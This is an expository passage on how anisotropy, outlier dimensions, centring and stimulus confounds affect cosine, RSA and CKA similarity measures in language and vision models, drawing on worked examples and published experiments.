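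$$\cos\approx\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+s^2}.$$

When $s$ is a third of the length of $m$, this comes to 0.9, so a score of 0.9 is typical for a pair of texts. Offsets nearly this large occur in practice. In the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images, two random text activations have an average cosine of 0.75, according to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026). Even a random text activation and a random image activation have an average cosine of 0.65.

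### Early measurements and explanations

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words at every layer of three models. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer.

The meaning of a cosine depends on the average for random words in the same layer. Suppose the vectors of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model hardly adjusts the word to its context. If they average 0.99, two uses of the word are typically less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from its similarity scores. This makes layers easier to compare, but it can't change which pairs within a layer are most alike, because it lowers every pair's score by the same amount.

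One early explanation for anisotropy was that rare and unused tokens push all the vectors away from the origin in one direction during training. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that build their vectors from characters or bytes, which rare tokens should affect much less. Those models were anisotropic too, as were the speech transformers and most of the image transformers it tested.

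Godey and colleagues suspect that the attention step causes the offset instead. When they added one fixed vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. In a BERT model saved at several points in training, the average query and key drifted along parallel directions as attention became more concentrated. They leave open whether the drift produces concentrated attention or results from it. Attention can't be the only cause, because Mamba, a language model with no attention step, can have an even larger offset.

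### A few coordinates can dominate the cosine

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can calculate how much each coordinate contributes to an average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia articles, in four models with 768 coordinates each. They also removed the largest contributor and measured how well the remaining coordinates explained the original cosines ($r^2$, where 1 means completely). The table shows one late layer per model and, for comparison, word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

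| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | $r^2$ after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

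The last two columns measure different problems. A large but nearly constant coordinate pushes every cosine towards 1 but barely affects the order of the pairs, whereas a coordinate that varies a lot determines that order. In BERT's layer 11, removing one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changes which tokens look alike. In GPT-2's last layer, removing one coordinate has less effect, but removing three lowers $r^2$ to 0.232.

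These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how far the predicted word probabilities moved. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the gap between their effect on cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller. Zeroing one of these coordinates still often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, so they are not useless.

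These dimensions also make it harder to choose stimuli, because they have distinctive values at full stops and at the first position of an input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 (GPT-2) and 0.56 (RoBERTa) for tokens elsewhere. If half the texts in a stimulus set end with a full stop and half don't, cosines between last-token vectors may separate them by punctuation.

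### What holds in newer models

Those four transformers are small and date from 2018 and 2019, but the offset also appears in Gemma-2, a 2024 model from Google. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) found that the length of Gemma-2's average vector grows from 25 to 424 across the layers. In the deeper layers, a vector's typical distance from that average is 0.6 to 0.7 times the average's length. By the formula above, a random pair would have a cosine of about 0.67 to 0.74.

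Some newer models also have individual activation values far larger than any in BERT's generation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Meta's Llama-3-8B stays around 30 to 40. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, such outliers coincide with a concentration of variance, with very few directions accounting for 95% of it. Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 don't show this concentration. Researchers often read activations from a middle layer, so the same cosine analysis could be sound in Llama and nearly meaningless in Qwen2.5.

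Researchers call these values massive activations. Adler and colleagues cite evidence that they stay roughly the same across contexts and act as a built-in bias that carries little information about the token. If so, many of them inflate cosines without changing the ranking of pairs by similarity. They would still distort a comparison in which only some of the vectors contain them.

The most extreme figures come from Mamba, which reads a text by updating one fixed-size state. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) gave a small Mamba model ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When they instead averaged the model's outputs over each sentence's tokens, the similarity was 0.453. They concluded that the anisotropy is a property of the raw state, not of the model as a whole.

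Their other results don't fit that conclusion. The same averaged outputs had an average cosine of 0.9966 on 1,500 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark. Many of those pairs are related in meaning, which should raise the figure, but probably not by this much. The 0.453 may therefore depend on the ten sentences they chose.

Final states with a cosine of 0.9999 can still carry information. By the formula above, that cosine leaves differences of about 1% of the average vector's length, and a classifier can use differences that small. Wagh and Singh trained classifiers on the final states. One, trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, gave the same answer for all 1,043 of them, which Wagh and Singh attributed to a nearly constant input. But another, trained on the same kind of state, was right 79% of the time about whether a sentence was positive or negative.

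Cosines can rank pairs of texts well even when they are all close to 1. In the same study, averaged vectors from RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.984, but their cosines still correlated at 0.65 with human ratings of similarity. The average cosine is therefore a poor test of whether cosine works. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, uses a better test, the share of total variance in the single most variable coordinate.

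Parupudi scored 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven sets of sentence pairs with human labels. On the ten encoders where the top coordinate held less than 1% of the variance, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. On the other nine, a rank-based measure beat it by 0.053 in Spearman correlation with the labels. The average cosine between random pairs is a misleading guide to whether other measures will do better. It is 0.70 in E5-large, a model trained for comparing texts, and only 0.57 in Qwen2.5-7B. But other measures beat cosine only in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top coordinate holds 15% of the variance, compared with 0.2% in E5-large.

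Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance from the nine affected encoders. Cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative measure shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that a few directions cause cosine's poorer performance, though removing them also removes anything else they encode.

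### Centring, standardising and ranking

Standardisation and rank measures are two other simple remedies besides mean-centring. Standardisation centres the vectors and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the set, so that every coordinate has the same variance. A rank measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector, so an extreme value such as 8,000 counts only as the largest in its vector.

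The difference between centring and standardising is easy to see with two coordinates. Suppose the first responds to final punctuation and the second to subject:

| Text | Raw | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, full stop | (110, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cats, no full stop | (90, 1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Interest rates, full stop | (110, −1) | (10, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Interest rates, no full stop | (90, −1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, −1) |

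The raw cosines are all above 0.999. Centring removes the offset, but punctuation then dominates the cosine, which is −0.98 for the two texts about cats and 0.98 for the two that end in a full stop. After standardising, both pairs have a cosine of 0, because subject and punctuation now count equally. RSA on Euclidean distances and CKA already ignore the offset, but punctuation still dominates them, since the two texts about cats are 20 apart and the two that end in a full stop are 2 apart.

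Timkey and van Schijndel compared the remedies by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising worked best, improving on raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising did. Centring alone helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked alike.

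After correction, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so at least part of the sharp drop that earlier researchers had found in the last layers came from the measure. They had inferred from the drop that these layers lose general word meaning.

None of this makes a plain language model a good tool for comparing texts. On Parupudi's nine affected encoders, cosine scores 0.324 and the best alternative scores about 0.055 higher. Plain cosine scores 0.602 on the ten encoders with well-spread variance, most of which were trained for comparing texts.

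### Whether standardising is justified

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that centring is enough. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of reusable directions, and check whether separate training runs find the same directions. In their view, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation favours the model's coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream. As evidence, they report that centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002.

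That drop is weak evidence, because centring forces the average towards zero whatever the data look like. Centred vectors add up to the zero vector, so all their dot products, including each vector's product with itself, add up to zero. If the $n$ vectors have equal length and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between different ones, then

$$n+n(n-1)\,\bar c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c=-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

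The average would be close to zero even if one coordinate decided every comparison, as in the example with the full stops.

The better argument is that standardised cosines depend on the choice of axes. If the four centred points in that example are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have the same standard deviation, so standardising changes no cosine and the cosine between the two texts about cats stays at −0.98. The rotation doesn't change centred cosines. Sweeney's results imply that some models' activations can be rotated this way without changing the output, so a standardised cosine can differ between two versions of a model that compute the same thing. Rank measures have this weakness too.

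In the models people use, however, the problem tends to be in single coordinates, so a remedy that works on coordinates will address it. Removing the directions with the most variance doesn't depend on the axes, but the analyst has to decide how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel found no number that helped much in GPT-2's last layer. On Parupudi's well-spread encoders, removing ten directions lowered cosine's score slightly, because those directions carried useful information.

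Agreement with human ratings also can't show whether standardising gives a better measure of which texts the model represents similarly. Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, and there is no evidence that the model does. Parupudi cites work in which removing outlier dimensions from BERT damaged the model, so shrinking them could hide information the model uses. A reasonable practice is to centre first, check how much of the variance the largest coordinate holds, and report results with and without standardising if the share is large.

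### Centring moves the zero point

Centring introduces a distortion of its own, which is largest in small sets of texts. With only two texts, the average lies halfway between their vectors $x$ and $y$, and the centred vectors are $(x-y)/2$ and $(y-x)/2$. Their cosine is −1 whenever $x$ and $y$ differ, whether the texts are paraphrases or a recipe and a tax form. For $n$ texts that are all equally far apart, every pair has a cosine of exactly $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.5 for three texts and about −0.11 for ten.

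A larger set doesn't remove the dependence. Take the pair (11, 10) and (10, 11) again, with its raw cosine of 0.995, and change only the other texts:

| Other texts in the set | Average | The pair after centring | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10.5, 10.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| (9, 10) and (10, 9) | (10, 10) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.98 |

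Suppose the pair is two sentences about cats. The second row is then a set of other sentences about cats, and the third is a set that includes financial news. The two sentences look opposed, unrelated or nearly identical depending on the set, although the model's activations for them don't change.

The reason is clear if we write the centred dot product in terms of distances:

$$(x-m)\cdot(y-m)=\tfrac12\big(\lVert x-m\rVert^2+\lVert y-m\rVert^2-\lVert x-y\rVert^2\big).$$

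A centred cosine is positive when the squared distance between the two texts is smaller than the sum of their squared distances from the average. It depends both on how close the two texts are and on where they lie relative to the rest of the set. A value near zero means that the pair is about as similar as a typical pair in the set, so two near-duplicates can have a value near zero if the whole set consists of near-duplicates.

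In the four-sentence RSA example, dropping a sentence removed some distances and left the others unchanged. With centred cosines, dropping a sentence also changes the values for all the remaining pairs. The same is true of the centred dot products inside CKA.

Centring can also improve a result misleadingly. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave the language model Mistral-7B short descriptions of 169 demographic groups, each defined by two attributes such as age and political party. He used RSA to compare the differences between groups in the model's activation space with the differences in their answers to real surveys. Centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when all the groups were pooled, but lowered it within each of the three kinds of group he checked separately, such as groups defined by age and party. Robbani attributes the pooled gain to differences in scale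 between the kinds of group, and reports results within each kind instead.

Researchers can keep the zero point fixed by computing the average activation once, on a large fixed collection of texts, and subtracting it in every analysis. A pair of texts then has the same similarity score in every stimulus set, though the score still depends on what the collection contains.

Subtracting the overall average can make unrelated stimuli look alike when a set mixes two kinds in unequal numbers. With nine texts for every image, the overall average lies a tenth of the way from the text average to the image average. After subtraction, the texts scatter around zero, while the images all lie far to one side and look alike. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* avoids this by subtracting the midpoint of the two averages, which doesn't depend on how many stimuli of each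 kind there are. It also rescales every vector to length 1 beforehand, because text activations in one of its models are about 19 times as long as image activations and would otherwise dominate the comparison.

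## Experiments on networks whose computation is known

Nobody can list everything a pretrained language model does with a sentence, so nobody can check its similarity scores against what it computes. Researchers can make this check with smaller networks. They choose training data that forces a network to rely on a particular feature, confirm from its answers that it does, and then compute the similarity score without using that knowledge. If networks that rely on different features score as similar, or networks that do the same task score as different, the score is a poor guide to what they compute.

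### Different features with the same geometry

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, began with two systems simple enough to write down. Both receive points in a plane. In one, the similarity of two points depends only on the straight-line distance between them:

$$\kappa(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

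In the other, it is the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers drew 100 points in two clusters, computed a similarity table for each system, and correlated the two tables. They did this for two stimulus sets:

| Stimulus set | Cluster centres | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.90 | 0.25 |
| B | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.90 | 1.00 |

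In set A, both systems separate the clusters, and their tables correlate strongly. In set B, the centres are exactly as far apart as in set A but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine system can't separate them and the correlation is low. Neither system changed between the tests. Dujmović and colleagues use "mimic effect" for a high score between systems that work differently, and "modulation effect" for a change in the score with the choice of stimuli.

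They then looked for both effects in VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They trained one copy to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained other copies on photographs in which they had altered a single pixel, whose position indicated the category. These copies sorted altered test photographs perfectly but were close to chance on unaltered ones, so they relied on the pixel alone. The first copy did equally well on both, so it did not use the pixel.

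To choose the pixel positions, the researchers computed the typical distance between each pair of the ten categories in the normal network. They then searched for ten positions whose pairwise distances had a correlation above 0.90 with the distances between categories. If cats were near dogs and far from ships in the normal network, for example, the cat pixel would be near the dog pixel and far from the ship pixel. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with positions whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the normal network's.

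On altered photographs, the copies with matching positions scored about as high against the normal network as two normally trained networks score against each other. The other copies scored much lower, although their pixels predicted the category just as reliably. On unaltered photographs, every pixel-reading copy scored low. A mimic effect therefore requires a feature that predicts the category and whose distances between categories follow the right pattern. Dujmović and colleagues call such a feature a second-order confound.

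The choice of photographs probably strengthened the effect. The researchers computed the scores from the five photographs in each category that produced the most typical responses. With typical examples, RSA depends mainly on the distances between categories, which are what the pixels imitate.

### The same test against brain recordings

Dujmović and colleagues repeated the test with recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The researchers replaced the pixel with a white 5-by-5-pixel patch and trained new networks that relied entirely on it. When the distances between the categories' patch positions matched the distances between categories in the recordings, these networks scored as similar to the recordings as a network trained on natural photographs.

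The researchers had copied the brain's geometry into the images, which no ordinary data set would do, so in a last study they placed the pixels without using the brain data. They compared networks with human brain responses to 92 images of faces, bodies and objects, and positioned the pixels according to the hierarchy of these categories. Pixels for living things lay closer to each other than to those for objects, and pixels for faces lay closer to each other than to those for bodies. Across five such arrangements, networks that relied on the pixel matched the human data as well as a network trained on natural images did. Networks trained with random pixel positions scored significantly lower.

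The brain studies are weaker evidence than the comparison between networks, because the monkeys and people saw only the original images, while the high network scores come from altered ones. On the original images, the patch-reading networks scored low against the monkeys. A confound in a real data set would be present for both the brain and the network, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified one in any existing set. They still call the mistaken inference probable, which goes further than their evidence. They establish only that a score as high as a normally trained network's doesn't rule out a confound.

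Someone who agrees with Churchland that a state's meaning lies in its position among other states might take the high score to show that the two networks represent the photographs alike when one pixel is altered. But that person would also have to conclude that the networks represent the photographs differently without that alteration, even though the networks themselves haven't changed.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three items is the odd one out. It then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgments and tested whether the fitting procedure could identify the model that had generated them. The procedure succeeded less than 80% of the time, even with millions of artificial judgments. It used a flexible linear fit rather than RSA,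 but the difficulty is similar, since the wrong model can match the data best.

### What carries over to text

These are all vision systems, and ordinary language-model training has no close equivalent to their single planted cue. But the argument also applies to text, because it depends only on distances and on features that vary together. Subject, length, punctuation and formality often change together from one source to another.

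Suppose one system responds only to a text's subject and another only to its length. Give both of them two ten-word notes about the sea and two hundred-word reports about tax. Each system places the two notes together, the two reports together, and the notes far from the reports. RSA is exactly 1. Now use a short and a long text about the sea, and a short and a long text about tax:

| Pair | Distance by subject | Distance by length |
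|---|---|---|
| Short sea, long sea | 0 | 1 |
| Short tax, long tax | 0 | 1 |
| Short sea, short tax | 1 | 0 |
| Long sea, long tax | 1 | 0 |
| Short sea, long tax | 1 | 1 |
| Long sea, short tax | 1 | 1 |

RSA falls to −0.5, and it approaches 0 as more texts of each of the four kinds are added. The second set exposes the mimic effect because it breaks the link between subject and length. An analyst can only break such links for features they have thought of, and natural texts vary in far more ways than anyone can list. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends using both natural stimuli and controlled ones that separate the important features, then testing on kinds of stimuli that the first analysis left out.

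Inputs can also produce a high score when neither network has learned anything. Similar inputs tend to have similar activation vectors in the first few layers of any network, even one with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared a pair of random image networks with a pair made up of a pretrained network and a further-trained version of it. Ordinary CKA did not give the trained pair the clearly higher score one would expect. Adjusting for similarity among the inputs lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, well below the trained pair's. A language model likewise starts from the tokens of a text, so two models could get a high similarity score on a set of texts partly because those texts share words.

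### Easy features dominate the score

A similarity score can mislead even when the features in a stimulus set are independent, because a network may represent one feature much more strongly than another that it uses just as reliably. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Each network had to report the value of a particular entry, which was easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which was hard.

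The networks performed both tasks perfectly on new lists. Both answers are linear readouts of the last hidden layer, so the two features play the same role there. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature for about 5%.

This gap has a large effect on similarity scores. Suppose a network represents only these two features, on perpendicular axes, with variances $v_E$ and $v_H$. If the features are uncorrelated in the stimulus set, linear CKA between this network and one that represents only the easy feature is

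$$\frac{v_E}{\sqrt{v_E^2+v_H^2}}.$$

With variances of 50% and 5%, the score is 0.995. The score against a network that represents only the hard feature has $v_H$ in the numerator instead, and is 0.10. With equal variances, both scores would be 0.71.

RSA on trained networks gave the same pattern. In *Representation biases*, networks that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to one another. Among networks trained on several tasks at once, those trained only on hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. The easy-task networks cannot do the hard tasks at all, so sorting these networks by similarity would put them in the wrong groups.

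Part of the reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann give the example of "exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is 1". One network might compute "$X$ or $Y$" and "$X$ and $Y$", then subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "$X$ but not $Y$" and "$Y$ but not $X$", then add them.

| $X, Y$ | First network's hidden layer | Second network's hidden layer | Answer of both |
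|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first network gives the middle two inputs identical vectors and places the outer two furthest apart. The second network does the reverse. The other four pairwise distances are 1 in both networks. RSA with Spearman correlation therefore gives −1, the lowest possible score, even though the two networks always produce the same output. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth used a symmetry of the stimuli to obtain different geometries for equivalent networks, but this example needs no symmetry in the task.

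The order in which a network learns features also affects how much variance they take up. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it. The gap closed only when Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance from every possible pattern of the relevant inputs, which covers all the ways of computing the feature from them. In transformers, features the model had to output earlier also tended to take up more variance. Two models with the same behaviour can therefore differ in geometry because they learned or output features in a different order.

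If language models have the same bias, their similarity scores could mostly reflect features such as subject matter and depend little on whether two models handle negation alike. These experiments don't measure whether this happens in language models, but they give a reason not to take a high score on ordinary text as evidence that two models handle everything in it alike.

### Whether representations are still worth analysing

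In *Representation biases*, the strongly represented features are real and affect the network's answers. The two-task networks look like the easy-task networks because they share a computation. So a high similarity score can be good evidence of partial agreement, provided that the stimuli rule out a confound, but it doesn't exclude large differences elsewhere.

Changing the measure does not clearly fix the bias. Cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance, gave similarly biased results. A measure that ignored variance altogether would have the opposite problem, because it would give noise as much weight as signal. In the network with two answers, for example, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on the output.

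Intervening on a feature can confirm that it affects the output, but researchers usually use the same variance-driven tools to choose the feature. *Representation biases* therefore recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, which would reveal abilities that the prominent features can't explain. This is easy for a network with two known tasks but much harder for a language model, for which the list of abilities to look for is incomplete.

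The paper's extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state is unreadable without the key, yet the final answer is correct. This proves that a system can compute with a feature that no simple measurement of its geometry would reveal. Nobody expects a language model to encrypt its activations, though, and the method is too slow for many practical uses.

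### Meaning and labels in toy languages

In other experiments, the geometry does follow a structure that the researchers built into the data. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on three invented languages. In the simplest language, each input consists of a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model has to predict one of eight labels. For example, the correct label for "768, dark red, small circle" is "red circle". Each label is a separate token, so the labels themselves don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

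The researchers compared the model's last-layer similarity matrix with two ideal matrices. The semantic matrix counts the attributes two inputs share, giving 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue star. The label matrix gives 1 to pairs of inputs with the same label and 0 to all other pairs. According to a theory called neural collapse, the model's matrix should match the label matrix after long training if every input has one correct label and the labels are equally common. Training should pull inputs with the same label together and space the labels equally far apart.

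The correlation with the semantic matrix rose early, to nearly 1 in some models, and then declined. The correlation with the label matrix kept rising over 10,000 passes through the data. The largest models showed both phases most strongly, so the early semantic geometry did not result from having too little capacity to separate the labels.

These correlations need a baseline, because the two ideal matrices are themselves similar. Each of the eight labels shares both attributes with itself, one attribute with four others, and none with the remaining three, which gives a correlation of 0.71 between the matrices. A model whose geometry had collapsed completely to labels would therefore still score 0.71 against the semantic matrix, entirely because of pairs with the same label. Zhao and colleagues recomputed the semantic score without those pairs, and the semantic signal remained. The label matrix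 has the same value for all the remaining pairs, so it can't account for any differences between them.

The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, the subject and verb of a template sentence jointly determine which objects can come next. In the other, which word is relevant depends on the sentence's nested structure. The early semantic peak appeared in both, though in the nested language the narrowest models kept more of the semantic geometry to the end of training. Label geometry was generally strongest near the output, while semantic structure could remain visible in earlier layers.

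The correct label still depends on both colour and shape, so a late fall in the semantic score doesn't show that a model has stopped using them. Large language models may never reach the late phase, because they train mostly on fresh text, whereas the toy models saw the same examples thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues also point out that real text contains short contexts with several possible continuations, and these can bring related contexts together.

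### Two synthetic languages with a shared grammar

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) extends this approach to comparisons between languages and between models. The researchers generated sentences from a branching tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol expanded into two others, and after four rounds the tree ended in 16 tokens. Two languages shared the rules for the upper levels but had different rules and symbols for the lower ones. To make a pair of translations, the researchers generated one upper tree and finished it in each language. The translations shared the upper levels, which stood in for meaning, but had no tokens in common.

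Doshi and colleagues compared neighbourhoods with mKNN and with information imbalance, which measures how highly a text's nearest neighbour in one system ranks among the text's neighbours in the other. An imbalance of 0 means the nearest neighbours agree perfectly, and 1 means the systems are unrelated.

In transformers trained on both languages, translations had little similarity near the input, were most similar in the middle layers, and became less similar again near the output. Similarity was higher between languages that shared more levels of the tree. With little training data, the models predicted tokens poorly and showed little similarity across languages. As the data grew, prediction improved and similarity increased. The same pattern across layers appeared between two models trained separately, one on each language. In this controlled setting, training on a shared hidden structure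 was enough to produce the kind of similarity that researchers report between real models.

Doshi and colleagues explain the pattern through belief propagation, the algorithm that makes the best possible predictions on such trees. It works up from the observed tokens, computing probabilities for the hidden symbols, then back down to predict the next token. If successive layers carry out successive steps, the middle layers represent the upper levels of the tree, which the languages share, and the outer layers handle each language's own rules. Networks they built from this algorithm gave similar curves. This agreement is somewhat less impressive because they chose one setting (how quickly used information fades) partly for its fit to trained models, and used a shorter version of the algorithm for one experiment.

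A prediction about real models is a better test. Each layer carries forward older, language-specific information and adds newly computed information. Removing the part of a layer's activations that a linear map can predict from the previous layer should therefore make translations look more alike. It did so in most layers of two pretrained language models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on English–Romanian and English–Polish sentence pairs from the European Parliament.

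Even in these networks, matching geometry did not guarantee that a classifier would transfer between languages. Doshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a shared hidden symbol from activations in one language and tested it on the other. If the model's training data contained no mixed-language sentences, the classifier transferred poorly however much data the model had seen, even though the geometries matched. With mixed sentences it could transfer, and halving their share roughly doubled the amount of training data needed. Activations for the two languages can form the same shape but lie along different directions, and a similarity measure that ignores rotation can't detect this difference.

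### When a match is informative

The pixel-reading networks and the synthetic-language models both produced high scores, but a high score supports an explanation only to the extent that the score would have been lower if the explanation were false. Translations in the synthetic languages have no tokens in common, so shared tokens can't explain their similarity. That similarity also rises with the number of shared levels, as the hypothesis of shared structure requires. In the pixel studies, the score rose when the researchers moved a pixel that the normal network ignored, so a high score there may not reflect how the network normally works.

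Changing the grammar behind a pretrained language model's training data and retraining the model would be expensive. But an analyst can choose texts for which the competing explanations predict different distances, such as the crossed texts about the sea and tax, which separate subject from length. The analyst can also score the explanations on the same texts, as Zhao and colleagues did with labels and meaning, and set aside the pairs of texts on which the explanations agree.

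## Comparing prompts and concepts inside one model

Texts that separate rival explanations are just as important when a researcher compares two kinds of prompt inside a single language model. The researcher can then compare the activation vectors directly with a cosine. But two prompts usually differ in many ways besides the one under study, so the cosine alone is usually not enough to conclude that the model represents two things alike or differently.

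### Translations, pictures and sounds

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested whether models place inputs with the same meaning close together, such as an English sentence and its Chinese translation, or a picture and its caption. They put 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs into a template and recorded the last token's vector at every layer of four models. The cosine similarity between translations rose above 0.8 in some middle layers.

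That figure says little on its own, because unrelated texts can have a cosine that high. Wu and colleagues therefore compared three texts at a time: a sentence $x$, its translation $y$, and a randomly chosen sentence $z$ in the same language as $y$. Their claim is that

$$\cos(x,y)>\cos(x,z).$$

$y$ and $z$ share a language and a template, so the template, the model's general offset and the difference between English and Chinese affect both sides of the comparison about equally. Any consistent gap must come from something $x$ shares with its translation but not with a random sentence. The gap was clear only in the middle layers, where it reached about 0.25. For pictures and captions it was about 0.04 at most, and for sounds and their labels about 0.05.

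These gaps are hard to compare with one another. Write $x=m_1+a$ and $y=m_2+b$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average vectors for the two kinds of input. A non-matching pair has an average dot product of $m_1\cdot m_2$, so subtracting the baseline leaves roughly

$$\cos(x,y)-\cos(x,z)\approx\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The offset cancels in the numerator but still adds to the vector lengths in the denominator. If two random inputs of the same kind have a cosine of $c_0$, the gap can't exceed about $1-c_0$. A gap of 0.04 is 80% of the maximum when $c_0$ is 0.95, but 5% when $c_0$ is 0.2. Pictures and captions could therefore match as closely as translations do, even though their gap is smaller.

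A random sentence is also an easy baseline to beat, because it usually differs from the translation in topic, length, names and numbers as well as in meaning. The comparison is enough for the claim that Wu and colleagues make, since topic is part of meaning, but it would not show that the middle layers represent what a sentence asserts. That would require a non-matching sentence such as "The bank did not raise rates in March" for "The bank raised rates in March".

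Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to an earlier layer to find the tokens closest to its vector. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its vectors between about layer 17 and layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern on English text. Wu and colleagues also tested Llama-2 on 6,923 commas between list items in the Python code of a programming benchmark. At these commas, the middle layers' vectors were closer to "and" than to the token that came next, and closer to "and" than to "or" or "not". The comparison with "or" and "not" is weaker evidence because "and" is by far the most common of the three words in English.

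### Self-examination and the word "glint"

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, asked whether a model processes the same word differently when it examines itself. In one prompt, Dadfar told Llama 3.1-8B to examine its own processing step by step and report any "glints", meaning moments of recognition or activation. In the other, Dadfar told it to describe a lake at sunrise, including how light glints off the water. Dadfar generated ten texts from each prompt and recorded the last-layer vector wherever the model wrote "glint".

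| Pairs of "glint" vectors | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Both from self-examination | 0.96 |
| Both from the lake scene | 0.97 |
| One from each | 0.53 |

Dadfar concludes that the model processes the word through different pathways depending on whether it is examining itself or describing something external. The two groups of vectors clearly differ, but differences between the prompts could explain this. "Glint" means a flash of recognition in one and reflected light in the other. One prompt leads to a list of observations and the other to descriptive prose, so the text before the word differs in subject, wording, format and probably length. The last layer is also used to predict the next token, and "of recognition" and "off the water" are very different continuations. Even a model with no representation of itself could be expected to produce different vectors for these two uses of the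 word.

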